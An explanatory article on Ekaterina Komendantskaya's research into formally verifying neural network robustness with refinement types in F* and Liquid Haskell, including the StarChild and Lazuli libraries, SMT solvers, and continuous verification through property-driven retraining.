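# Ekaterina Komendantskaya on refinement types and continuous verification of neural networks

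## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what is a refinement type?

Ekaterina Komendantskaya is a computer scientist who works on the verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range. She is a professor at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and at the University of Southampton. According to AISEC, a project on secure AI that she leads, she established the Lab for AI and Verification at Heriot-Watt in 2019. She came to the subject from logic. The selected publications on her home page start with work on the proof assistant Coq in 2008, followed by logic programming and then neural networks. Two of her 2020 papers treat verification as a problem for programming languages. *Neural networks, secure by construction* (Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020) presented two software libraries,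 StarChild and Lazuli, that let a programmer state a property of a network as a type and use the type checker to prove it. *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz, 2020), a three-page abstract for an invited talk, proposed a repeating cycle of training and proof, in which the network may change until the proof succeeds.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function from a list of numbers to a list of numbers. We write this as N : Rⁿ → Rᵐ, where R stands for the real numbers, n is the length of the input and m is the length of the output. For a network that reads 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, n is 784 (one number per pixel) and m is 10 (one score per digit). The network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

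The building block is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. With two inputs, that is:

y = S(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

A training algorithm compares the neuron's outputs with the desired outputs in example data and adjusts the constants b, w₁ and w₂ to reduce the error. In their slides for the 2020 talk *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke use a neuron that computes the logical AND of its inputs. Its bias is −0.9 and both weights are 0.5. The activation function S is a step function, which returns 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

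| x₁ | x₂ | Total before activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

Infinitely many other choices of the three constants give the same four outputs. A larger network has many such neurons arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

The table covers four inputs, but the neuron accepts any two real numbers. The four rows don't determine its output for 0.95 and 0.83, and this kind of gap turned out to matter a great deal for image networks.

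### Adversarial examples and two definitions of robustness

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors reported that they could change an otherwise accurate network's answer by altering an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The finding was puzzling because these networks did well on images that were not in their training data, but failed on images that looked identical to ones they got right. The first attempts to verify networks followed in 2017. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), which Komendantskaya co-wrote, still describes the problem as unresolved, and research continues in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

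Even in a single neuron, tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose a neuron takes 784 pixels as inputs and every weight has size 0.5, some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the weighted sum by 784 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3.92. Random noise within the same limits mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the sum by about 0.08. The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks, does the same thing to a whole network. As Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, it works out which direction of change in each input number increases the network's error, then moves that number by a fixed amount in that direction.

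Robustness is the property that rules such attacks out. To define it, take a known input x̂ (a photograph from the data set, say) and a small number ε. The ε-ball around x̂ is the set of all inputs no further than ε away:

B(x̂, ε) = {x ∈ Rⁿ : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}

The double bars stand for a distance, and somebody has to choose which one, just as somebody has to choose ε. On one reading, a network is robust around x̂ if the class stays the same throughout the ball:

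for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies argmax N(x) = y

Here argmax picks out the class with the highest score and y is the correct class of x̂. On the other reading, the output moves by at most some small amount δ:

for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

Casadio and colleagues call the first classification robustness and the second standard robustness. Neither implies the other. If a network's scores for two classes change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the class flips, but standard robustness with a δ of 0.05 allows the change. If the scores go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the class stays the same, but the output changes by much more than that δ. Standard robustness also doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a network that is consistently wrong around x̂ can satisfy it. Casadio and colleagues nevertheless recommend avoiding the class-based definition where possible,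 partly because some images are ambiguous and a small change to them ought to change the class.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

Both definitions begin with "for all x", and the ball contains infinitely many x. Passing every test in a finite test set therefore doesn't establish robustness, although a single failure refutes it. Cordeiro and colleagues also conclude that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are not in the data.

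Even a large random sample may miss errors in practice, as the AND neuron shows. If both inputs can vary by up to 0.11 around 1, the neuron gives the wrong answer only when x₁ + x₂ falls below 1.8. These inputs form a triangle in one corner of the square of allowed inputs, covering about one part in 242 of its area. A tester who draws a hundred random points has roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no error.

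Casadio and colleagues compared random sampling with formal verification on small image networks, some trained on pictures of clothing and others on traffic signs. When they sampled random points in the balls around the images, the output-distance property held at 100% of them, and a variant of classification robustness held at more than 98%. They then ran Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, which has to account for every point in a ball. For the networks with ordinary training, it proved classification robustness in the balls around only 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the traffic signs. These results do not contradict each other, because sampling estimates how often a random point fails, while Marabou checks whether any point fails, and an attacker needs only one.

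### How a solver proves a claim about every input

An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and decides whether any values of its variables make it true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are sets of rules, such as those for the arithmetic of integers or real numbers. Z3 is a widely used example.

A solver of this kind looks for one solution, but robustness is a claim about all inputs, so the solver is given the claim's negation. P(x) is the precondition, "x is in the ball", and Q(N(x)) is the postcondition, "the network's output on x is acceptable". The claim that P(x) always implies Q(N(x)) is false exactly when some x satisfies P(x) but not Q(N(x)), so the solver searches for such an x. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample, a concrete adversarial input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

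Take the AND neuron again, with both inputs within 0.1 of 1. The solver has to satisfy three conditions together:

- x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1
- x₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1
- −0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is less than 0 (so the output is 0, which is wrong)

The first two conditions imply that 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂ are each at least 0.45, so the total is at least 0, which contradicts the third condition. No solution exists, so the neuron is robust at all of the infinitely many points in the square. If we widen the range to 0.2, the solver can return x₁ = x₂ = 0.8, where the total is −0.1 and the output is wrong.

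So 0.1 is the exact limit when each input can vary on its own by up to ε, which makes the "ball" of allowed inputs a square. With ordinary straight-line distance, the ball is a disc that leaves out the square's dangerous corner, and the neuron stays robust up to an ε of about 0.141. A claim that a network is "robust to 0.1" therefore means little unless the distance measure is specified.

For linear conditions like these, Z3 uses a version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, so it doesn't go through the points one at a time. On harder formulas, a solver can also run out of time or stop without an answer, and then we don't know whether the network is robust.

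### Refinement types

In a programming language, a type describes a set of values, such as integers, pieces of text or lists of real numbers. A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if, for instance, a piece of text could end up where a function needs a number. But ordinary types are too coarse to catch some errors. In *Refinement Types*, Jhala and Vazou (2020) give the example that knowing a divisor is an integer does not rule out dividing by zero.

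A refinement type narrows an ordinary type with a logical condition. The name dates from 1991, and the idea of attaching conditions to types goes back at least to the 1970s. The type of positive real numbers is:

x : R{x > 0}

The part before the braces is the ordinary type, and the part inside is the refinement. Functions can have refinements too, one on the input and one on the output, and these work as a precondition and a postcondition. Jhala and Vazou use a function called inc, which adds one to a number:

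inc : (x : int{x ≥ 0}) → (v : int{v > x})

This type specifies that, given any non-negative integer, inc returns a larger one. The type checker derives from the function body that the result v equals x + 1, then has to show that x ≥ 0 and v = x + 1 together imply v > x. It passes the negation of this implication to an SMT solver, the solver finds no solution, and the checker accepts the program.

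In the next example, a function inc2 takes a positive integer y, calls inc on y − 1, and is declared to return a positive result. The checker must show that y − 1 is not negative, since otherwise the call to inc is illegal, and that any integer greater than y − 1 is positive. Both hold because y is a whole number, so y > 0 means y ≥ 1. Both would fail for real numbers, as y = 0.5 shows, so the result depends on which theory the solver uses. At this stage the checker uses only the type of inc, not its body.

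Robustness fits this form exactly. For a sample x̂ with class ŷ, and a network that outputs the class directly, Komendantskaya and colleagues write it as the type:

N : (x : Rⁿ{‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : R{y = ŷ})

The refinement on the input is the ε-ball, and the refinement on the output fixes the class. The "for all" is still there, since a function type covers every value that the input type allows. For the other reading of robustness only the output changes:

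N : (x : Rⁿ{‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : Rᵐ{‖y − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ})

Checking that a network has one of these types is the same task as proving it robust around x̂.

Each type covers one ball around one sample, so a network that should be robust around ten thousand images needs ten thousand checks, and inputs outside all the balls remain uncovered. Verifying a network is also harder than verifying inc2. A programmer knows what inc is for and can write down its type, but nobody knows what condition to put on a neuron in the middle of a trained network. In their slides, Komendantskaya and colleagues treat the input and the output as the only parts of a network with a clear meaning. The solver therefore has to handle the network as a whole.

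### F* and Liquid Haskell

F* is a general-purpose functional programming language for writing programs together with proofs about them. Before a program runs, F* translates the conditions in the program's types into logic. It then typically passes them to the SMT solver Z3, as *Interfacing with an SMT solver*, a chapter of the language's official guide, explains.

Liquid Haskell adds refinement types to Haskell, an established functional language. It runs as a plugin to the Haskell compiler and uses the solver Z3 to check the conditions in those types. Programmers write the conditions next to ordinary Haskell functions, and the software company Tweag (2022) points out that the functions themselves don't change.

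Programs in these languages are easier to translate into an SMT solver's logic than programs in Python, which most people use to build neural networks. In a purely functional program, a function's result depends only on its arguments, and running it changes nothing else. Komendantskaya and colleagues call this referential transparency. It makes a definition such as "neuron x₁ x₂ = S(−0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)" a true equation, which a tool can copy into the solver's logic almost unchanged. In that logic, equal inputs to a function always give equal outputs. A Python function may break that rule, for example by reading a counter that goes up with each call, so a tool would first have to model everything else the function could read or change.

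Jhala and Vazou restrict their refinements to formulas that a solver can always decide, which keeps type checking predictable. F* permits much richer formulas, but Z3 sometimes fails to prove a true one, so F* may reject a program that contains no error. A user of F* also has to trust both the translation and Z3, because Z3's answer comes without a separate proof to inspect.

A year before the two papers, Komendantskaya (2019) compared the options on a single neuron in *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, the slides of a May 2019 talk. She first tried Python with Z3. Z3 could not directly access the neuron in the Python program, so she had to generate a finite grid of inputs, run them through the neuron, and prove with pen and paper that the grid covered the region. She then tried Coq, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person builds a proof and the machine checks it.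 Coq let her define the neuron exactly (with fractions in place of real numbers), but when she asked for the neuron's output on the inputs 1 and 1, Coq printed a long unsimplified expression instead of a number.

Komendantskaya had more success with F*, where Z3 proved that a neuron with weights of 0.194 and 0.195 and a threshold of 0.184 outputs 1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.5. The smallest possible weighted sum for such inputs is 0.1945, which is above the threshold. However, F* could not automatically prove a lemma about one specific input, again 1 and 1, although the general claim already covered it. She concluded that F* was a good idea but needed further development, and that it needed better links to Python.

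## How do StarChild and Lazuli check a network by checking its type?

StarChild is an F* library that works on networks already trained in Python. Komendantskaya and colleagues describe four steps in the slides for their 2020 talk. The user first trains a network with Keras, a Python library for neural networks. A script then exports the trained network to an F* file. Next, the user writes the property to prove as a type. Last, the user runs the F* type checker, which passes the resulting formulas to Z3.

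### From Keras to F*

The export script replaced some error-prone handwork. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019), Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues trained an AND neuron in Python and got weights of 0.19388244 and 0.19471828 and a bias of −0.18375655. They rounded these numbers to three decimal places for the F* proof, so the proof was about a slightly different neuron. They also tried sending numbers from Z3 back to Python. When they asked for 10 decimal places instead of 20, Z3 returned "0.9500000000?", and Python stopped with an error because it could not read this as a number.

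StarChild's script copies the weights from Keras into F* once, before any proving starts. F* doesn't check the script, so if the script copied a weight wrongly, F* would prove things about the wrong network. F* also treats the weights as exact real numbers, while Keras rounds at every step of a calculation.

According to the *StarChild* README, the script can convert only some Keras models. The library supports feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its outputs only to the next layer. It supports three activation functions in these networks. ReLU returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), that rises from 0 to 1. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The slides also use the step function from the AND neuron, under the name "Threshold".

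In the F* file, a layer consists of its weights, its biases and the name of its activation function. For the AND neuron these are 0.5 and 0.5, −0.9, and Threshold. The network as a whole has the type:

model : network 2 1 1

The numbers stand for two inputs, one output and one layer. These sizes are refinements too. A vector of length n is a list with a condition on its length, which amounts to:

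vector R n = (xs : list R{length xs = n})

If the user leaves out a weight, or gives the AND neuron three inputs, F* rejects the program before it checks robustness. In a deeper network, a layer with 64 outputs has to feed a layer with 64 inputs, and a Python programmer usually discovers a mismatch only when the program runs. For *CheckINN*, Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) moved to a language without refinement types and had to program these checks by hand.

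### The AND neuron as a type

The slides start with a weak type for the neuron:

neuron : (x₁ : R) → (x₂ : R) → (y : R{y = 0 ∨ y = 1})

The symbol ∨ means "or". This type holds for all inputs, since the step function never returns anything except 0 and 1, but it doesn't tell us which inputs give which answer. So the slides define an input x as "truthy" if |1 − x| ≤ ε and "falsey" if |0 − x| ≤ ε, and then state a stronger type:

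test : (x₁ : R{truthy x₁}) → (x₂ : R{truthy x₂}) → (y : R{y = 1})

The definition of test is "test = neuron", so test is the same function as neuron with a narrower type. This is what Kokke and colleagues mean when they write that a user can state a property without changing how the program represents the network.

The type checker needed only the type of inc to check inc2 in the earlier example. The type of neuron isn't enough here, because "y is 0 or 1" does not imply "y is 1". F* has to replace neuron with its definition, and Z3 then searches for truthy inputs that make the total negative.

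The slides use an ε of 0.1, the largest value for which this neuron passes the type check. At the worst inputs, 0.9 and 0.9, the total is 0, so the proof succeeds, but it would fail with a bias of −0.9000001. With an ε of 0.11, the program fails the type check. The inputs 0.89 and 0.89 are a counterexample, because the total is −0.01 and the neuron returns 0.

A full specification of AND also covers the other rows of its truth table, which have much more room:

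| Intended inputs | Worst case | Total there | Correct as long as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 − ε and 1 − ε | 0.1 − ε | ε ≤ 0.1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 + ε and ε | −0.4 + ε | ε < 0.4 |
| 0 and 0 | ε and ε | −0.9 + ε | ε < 0.9 |

The bias is therefore badly chosen. With a bias of −0.75, the first two totals become 0.25 − ε and −0.25 + ε, and the neuron is correct on every row for any ε below 0.25. No choice of weights can do better, because at an ε of 0.25 the neuron would have to return 0 at (1.25, 0.25) and at (0.25, 1.25), so both totals would be negative. The point (0.75, 0.75) lies halfway between them, so its total would be the average of those two totals and also negative, but the neuron has to return 1 there.

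A user can also write the property as an assertion, as the README does, that for all x₁ and x₂, if both are truthy, then running the model on them gives 1. Z3 receives essentially the same problem, but a type stays attached to the function, so any other F* program that calls test must first prove that its inputs are truthy.

### A sigmoid that returns exactly zero

The README's example is an AND gate with a sigmoid in place of the step function. Both weights are 228300/13 (about 17,561.5), the bias is −337910/13 (about −25,993.1), and ε is 0.24, just below the limit of 0.25. The README presents the gate as robust and contains four assertions, one for each row of the truth table. Each assertion requires an output of exactly 0 or 1.

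Take the row where the first input should be 1 and the second 0, and push both up by the full 0.24. The inputs are 1.24 and 0.24, which add up to 1.48, and the total is:

(228300 × 1.48 − 337910) / 13 = (337884 − 337910) / 13 = −2

The sigmoid of −2 is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.119. The assertion requires 0, so it is false for the true sigmoid. The true sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, although for large totals the difference is too small to matter.

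F* can only have accepted the assertion if "Sigmoid" in StarChild stands for something simpler. Z3 doesn't handle exponentials such as e⁻ᶻ, so a library has to replace the curve with straight pieces, which is called linearisation. The slides credit the APLAS paper with this solution. The README doesn't give the replacement, so its formula has to be inferred. The line 0.25z + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, fits the numbers very well. It is tangent to the sigmoid at z = 0 and reaches 0 at z = −2, exactly the total at the worst inputs, so the assertion holds at an ε of 0.24 and fails at anything larger. A flatter line such as 0.2z + 0.5 would give 0.1 at that point, and the assertion would fail.

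| Inputs | Total z | True sigmoid | 0.25z + 0.5, cut off | Asserted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9,130 | just under 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.76 and 0.76 | about 700 | just under 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.24 and 0.24 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.24 and 0.24 | about −17,564 | just over 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the proof guarantees about the original network

The proof is about the linearised gate, but this gate is small enough that we can work out by hand what follows for the original. The gap between the sigmoid and the cut-off line is widest at z = −2 and z = 2, where it is 0.119. So where the linearised gate returns 0, the original returns at most 0.119, and where it returns 1, the original returns at least 0.881. If the user rounds the output to the nearest whole number, the original gate is robust too.

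A stricter property can hold for the linearised gate but not for the original. One example is standard robustness around the input (1, 0) with a δ of 0.1, which allows the output to move by at most 0.1. The linearised gate's output doesn't move at all, but the original's can rise from almost 0 to 0.119, which violates the property. Testing would be very unlikely to reveal this, because the original's output exceeds 0.1 only in a corner of the square of allowed inputs that takes up about one part in 3.7 billion of its area.

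The gap can grow with more layers. A neuron in the next layer that takes 64 sigmoid outputs, each with a weight of size 0.5, could receive a total off by as much as 64 × 0.5 × 0.119 = 3.8. That could easily change the answer, so a proof about a deep linearised network guarantees little about the original unless somebody also bounds the accumulated error.

This problem doesn't affect every network. ReLU already consists of two straight pieces, so it needs no replacement. Softmax contains exponentials, but it never changes which score is highest, so a proof about the predicted class can leave it out. With the sigmoid, a simple solution is to use the linearised network instead of the original. The proof then applies to the network people run, although someone has to check that it is still accurate enough. In their PPDP abstract, Komendantskaya and colleagues argue for this freedom to change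 the network, and they list linearisation during or after training as one way to use it.

### The same gate in Liquid Haskell

Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli*, a catalogue page that includes the Liquid Haskell library's README, has the same sigmoid gate with each weight rounded to 17561.5 and the bias to −25993.1.

In Lazuli, refinements are written in marked comments above ordinary Haskell code. The gate's Haskell type is "Network", with no sizes. The comment above it gives the refined type "NetworkN 2 1", for two inputs and one output. An ordinary Haskell compiler skips the comment, while Liquid Haskell reads both the comment and the code. In F*, the sizes are part of the type itself, and they include the number of layers.

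Another comment marks the gate with the word "reflect", which makes Liquid Haskell copy the gate's definition into the solver's logic. Without it, Liquid Haskell would have only the gate's type, which doesn't contain the weights. The AND neuron in F* raised the same difficulty, but here the programmer has to ask for the definition explicitly.

Lazuli also states properties differently. The README defines a type called TRUE, which contains only one of the two Boolean values:

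TRUE = {v : Bool | v == True}

A property is then a function that runs the network, compares the output with the expected answer and returns the result of the comparison. For the first row of the truth table, the function has this type:

test5 : Truthy → Truthy → TRUE

If Liquid Haskell accepts the type, the comparison comes out true for every pair of truthy inputs. Without its comment, test5 is still a normal Haskell function, and a programmer can run it on individual inputs as a test. (The README's definition of Truthy introduces a variable v and then puts the condition on x, presumably by mistake.)

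Linearisation does almost no harm in Lazuli's example because each input can vary by only 0.1. In the hardest case with an expected output of 0, the inputs are 1.1 and 0.1, and the total is about −4,919. The true sigmoid of that total is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish from 0. StarChild's example looks worse only because its ε reaches exactly the point where the cut-off line begins to rise.

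### How far the method scales

Kokke and colleagues concluded from their first experiments that the approach could greatly reduce the burden of verifying networks. They write that a user states the property in the same language as the program and doesn't even have to learn about SMT solvers. The AND gates support the first of these points. The definitions and the four assertions take up only a few lines, and none mention Z3.

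The property is still easy to write for larger networks. In their slides, Komendantskaya and colleagues write one for handwritten digits: for every image x within 0.01 of a sample image, the ten output scores stay within 0.1 of the sample's scores. Apart from the sample's own numbers, it takes a single line of F*. But they introduce it as something "we want to say", and the small network they have in mind has 101,770 constants. The obstacle, according to the abstract of the APLAS paper, is that SMT solvers "do not scale to the sizes required for neural network verification."

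According to StarChild's README, F* "chokes up" on the larger of the library's two example networks, both trained on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The README's sample command converts a network whose file name contains "PCA 100", "ReLU 64" and "Softmax 10", but the README doesn't identify it as the larger or the smaller of the two. PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard way to summarise data in fewer numbers, so this network apparently takes 100 numbers per picture instead of 784 pixels and has a hidden layer of 64 neurons. That makes 100 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 10 + 10 = 7,114 constants, about a fourteenth as many as in the digit network. A proof about this network would use a ball around the 100 summary numbers, and someone would still have to work out what this means for the pixels.

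It is also unclear what F* failed to prove. Checking sizes and checking robustness are both type checking, so F* may have failed on a robustness property, or it may have had trouble just confirming that thousands of numbers form matrices of the right shape.

Part of the difficulty is that StarChild stores matrices as lists of lists. This makes size checks convenient, but a solver has to work through the definition of a list one item at a time to reach an entry. In *Neural Networks in Imandra*, Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya (2022) found that this makes verification very inefficient, and they note that the APLAS paper had already reported the same effect. A better data structure would help, but they also point out that general-purpose SMT solvers don't scale to this kind of problem.

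These limits weaken the claim that users needn't learn about solvers. When a check fails, F* usually reports only that it could not prove the property. The network may have an adversarial example, as the AND neuron does at an ε of 0.11, or Z3 may have run out of time, and a user who knows nothing about solvers has no good way to tell which. The sigmoid example raises a similar problem when a check succeeds. Someone who reads "Sigmoid" in the F* file will take it to mean the usual curve and believe that the gate returns 0 when it returns 0.119. To interpret the result correctly, the user has to know that Z3 cannot handle exponentials.

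Ecosyste.ms' *StarChild* page dates the library's repository to January 2020 and its last change to March 2023. Its owner archived it on 5 September 2023. By then the group had moved to other tools. Komendantskaya and Aspinall write in a report on their project that they initially used F* and Liquid Haskell, then built a Z3-based verifier for Python models and an extension for the proof assistant Agda. The group's more recent work, such as *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), still uses a typed functional language to state properties but leaves the proofs about the network to solvers built for that purpose.

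## What is continuous verification, and why would it need a programming language?

A type checker can accept or reject a network, but it can't repair one. Continuous verification responds to a rejection by changing the network and trying the proof again. Komendantskaya and colleagues presented the idea in September 2020 in an invited talk at PPDP, a conference on declarative programming, which includes functional and logic languages. In the abstract, they argue for a position and report no new experiment. Their tools are F* and Liquid Haskell. The group presented *CheckINN*, a paper on the prover Imandra, at the same conference two years later. They acknowledge that part of the funding came from CONVENER (Continuous Verification of Neural Networks), a UK project that Komendantskaya led with David Aspinall.

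### Four obstacles

Someone who verifies ordinary software can pick out the parts that matter, such as the function that checks a password, and prove those correct. Komendantskaya and colleagues point out that a neural network has no such parts, so the solver has to handle the whole network.

And even a small network is big for a solver. The authors' digit network reads 784 pixels and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and ten outputs:

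784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 constants

If we write out the ten outputs as formulas, each one contains all 128 hidden neurons, and each hidden neuron contains all 784 pixels. Every pixel then occurs at least 128 × 10 = 1,280 times in the query, for a total of about a million occurrences. A translator can avoid some of this by naming each hidden neuron's value, so that each pixel occurs only 128 times. A worse problem is that ReLU, described as linear in the abstract, actually has two straight pieces, and a solver may have to work out which piece applies at each neuron. With 128 neurons there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The authors expected this query to overwhelm any SMT solver, although the network is small by machine learning standards.

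Curved activation functions are the third obstacle. As of 2020, the only nonlinear arithmetic Z3 supported was multiplication, and it was slower and less reliable there. MetiTarski was the only solver the authors knew of that handled exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions directly. According to its documentation, it was very unlikely to find a proof with more than four or five variables, and the digit network has 784.

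In their slides, Komendantskaya and colleagues add that a verifiable network may be hard to find. A trained network may lack the property, and then a faster solver only helps users find that out sooner. This is probably the most serious of the four obstacles, given how rarely Marabou could prove classification robustness for networks with ordinary training.

### Proving a different network

With hand-written code, we normally have to verify the program we were given. But Komendantskaya and colleagues point out that many neural networks would do the same job, and we usually don't care which one we get as long as it is accurate enough. So we may verify and deploy a different network from the one we were given.

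The AND neuron shows how this works. With its bias of −0.9 it fails at an ε of 0.2, but the bias doesn't have to be −0.9. If we keep the weights, every bias from −0.8 up to (but not including) −0.7 gives the right answer on all four rows of the truth table. We can change the bias to −0.75, prove the new neuron correct and use it instead.

This unbroken range of good biases illustrates one sense of "continuous". Training adjusts real numbers in small steps, while solvers work with discrete logic. The authors want to turn this mismatch into an advantage. "Continuous" also means "ongoing" here, because the cycle of training and proof may repeat indefinitely, especially if new data keep coming in.

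They list three ways to change a network:

- **Make it smaller.** Pruning removes weights or neurons, and quantisation replaces the weights by coarser values. Halving the hidden layer of the digit network would leave 50,890 constants and 2⁶⁴ combinations of ReLU pieces, the square root of the original number.
- **Linearise it.** The sigmoid gates showed what this can cost in accuracy.
- **Retrain it for the property.** The property becomes part of the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

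Smaller and more linear networks make a proof easier to find, but they may still lack the property. Retraining addresses this. In the full cycle, the user trains a network, runs the verifier, and, if the proof fails, changes the network and runs the verifier again.

In the slides, the user may also "modify constraints", which means changing the property itself. This is sometimes necessary. For example, no single neuron can compute AND with an ε of 0.25, so a cycle with that goal would never end. But this also makes success easier to claim, because someone could keep lowering ε until a proof goes through.

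The proof covers only the replacement network. Someone still has to check that this network is still accurate and that it is the one people run. If it is retrained again, the proof no longer applies and the verifier has to run again. Even without retraining, rounding can make the deployed program differ from the verified one. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs on which the rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the network in exact arithmetic.

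### How a property enters the loss function

A differentiable logic translates a logical formula into a number that training can reduce. DL2, which the PPDP abstract cites, dates from 2019 and was one of the first for neural networks. It turns the condition t ≤ t′ into the penalty max(0, t − t′), which is zero if the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary error and this penalty.

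For the AND neuron, the total must be at least 0 when both inputs are within 0.2 of 1. The worst inputs are 0.8 and 0.8, where the total is b + 0.8 for a bias of b, so the penalty is max(0, −b − 0.8). At a bias of −0.9, the penalty is 0.1. Training can reduce it to zero by raising the bias to −0.8. The penalty then has no further effect, which leaves the neuron at the edge of the acceptable range.

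For a large network, nobody knows the worst input in advance. Training programs usually search for it with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method and keeps the result inside the ball. The attack can miss the worst input, so a penalty of zero on the inputs it finds doesn't prove that the penalty is zero throughout the ball.

### Training as filling in a blank

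Komendantskaya and colleagues write a conventional verification problem as Γ ⊢ f : A, which means that, given the background theory Γ, the function f has type A. We have f and A, and we need a proof. If we can't find one, continuous verification lets us look for another function f′ of the same type that we can prove correct. Programming-language researchers already know this problem as type-driven program synthesis, in which a program searches for code that has a given type.

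In their slides, Komendantskaya and colleagues show it as a program with a hole in it:

verify : (x : Rⁿ{|x̂ − x| < ε}) → (y : Rᵐ{|ŷ − y| < ε′})

verify x = run ?NETWORK? x

Here x̂ is a sample image and ŷ is its list of scores. Verification means checking the type once a network fills the hole, and training means finding a network to fill it. Ideally, the programmer would specify only the property and the network's basic shape, and the tools would run the cycle.

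No such tool existed in 2020, and StarChild left training entirely to Python. The authors described the "missing part" as a synthesis algorithm, inside a typed language, that works like the training-verification cycle. Cordeiro and colleagues still presented this as a goal in 2025. They expected generating code from a specification to be much easier than checking finished code, but they also cited the APLAS paper as evidence that checking such rich types efficiently remains hard.

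The analogy with synthesis is limited because the type describes very little of what we want. A network that ignores its input and always returns ŷ satisfies the type above. Types for many images would rule out this network, but they wouldn't cover images outside the balls. The data have to supply the rest, so the algorithm must find a network that both has the type and fits the data.

A stronger reason for a common language is that without one, people write the property twice, once for training and once for the verifier, and the two versions may differ. Classification robustness uses argmax, which is not differentiable, so DL2 can't train for it directly. Its designers instead required the correct class to score above a threshold such as 0.52. This implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities, since no other class can then exceed 0.48. It doesn't if they are raw scores,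 because the correct class could score 0.6 and another class 5. Vehicle, a language the group built later, compiles a single specification for both training and verification.

### Does training for a property make it provable?

The slides put "a word of caution" next to training with constraints and refer to a 2020 master's thesis by Marco Casadio. Casadio and colleagues then tested the idea in a study published in 2022, one of the CONVENER project's main results. They trained four networks on clothing images and four on traffic signs. Each had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, reduced from 100 in their other experiments to make verification with Marabou feasible. One network in each group had ordinary training. The others were also trained for the score threshold, for standard robustness, or for Lipschitz robustness, which requires the output to change by at most L times as much as the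 input. The researchers then used Marabou to try to prove properties around 200 test images per data set, with an ε of 0.1.

| Trained for | Clothing: same class proved | Clothing: standard robustness proved | Signs: same class proved | Signs: standard robustness proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Score threshold | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
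| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

Training for standard robustness improved standard robustness but barely helped keep the class the same. Training for the score threshold had almost no effect. One likely reason is that these networks produced raw scores between −100 and 100 rather than probabilities, so meeting the threshold did not guarantee that the class stayed the same.

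Casadio and colleagues conclude that it helps to train for a stronger property than the one you want to prove. Lipschitz robustness is stronger than standard robustness in principle, and their settings made it much stricter. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, it allows the output to move by at most 1, while their version of standard robustness allowed 10. Part of the improvement may come from the tighter limit. Marabou did not prove Lipschitz robustness for any of the images, even for the networks trained for it, and the researchers think proving it is not yet feasible for such solvers.

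Later work extended the method to other properties and measured its effect on accuracy. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier for standard robustness with an ε of 0.3 and a δ of 0.05. With ordinary training, the property held on 0.49% of the inputs that their attack produced. Training with DL2 raised this to 92.38% and lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, raised it to 92.18% but lowered accuracy to 86.27%. They ran no verifier in this experiment, and they acknowledge that such training provides "(almost) no formal guarantees".

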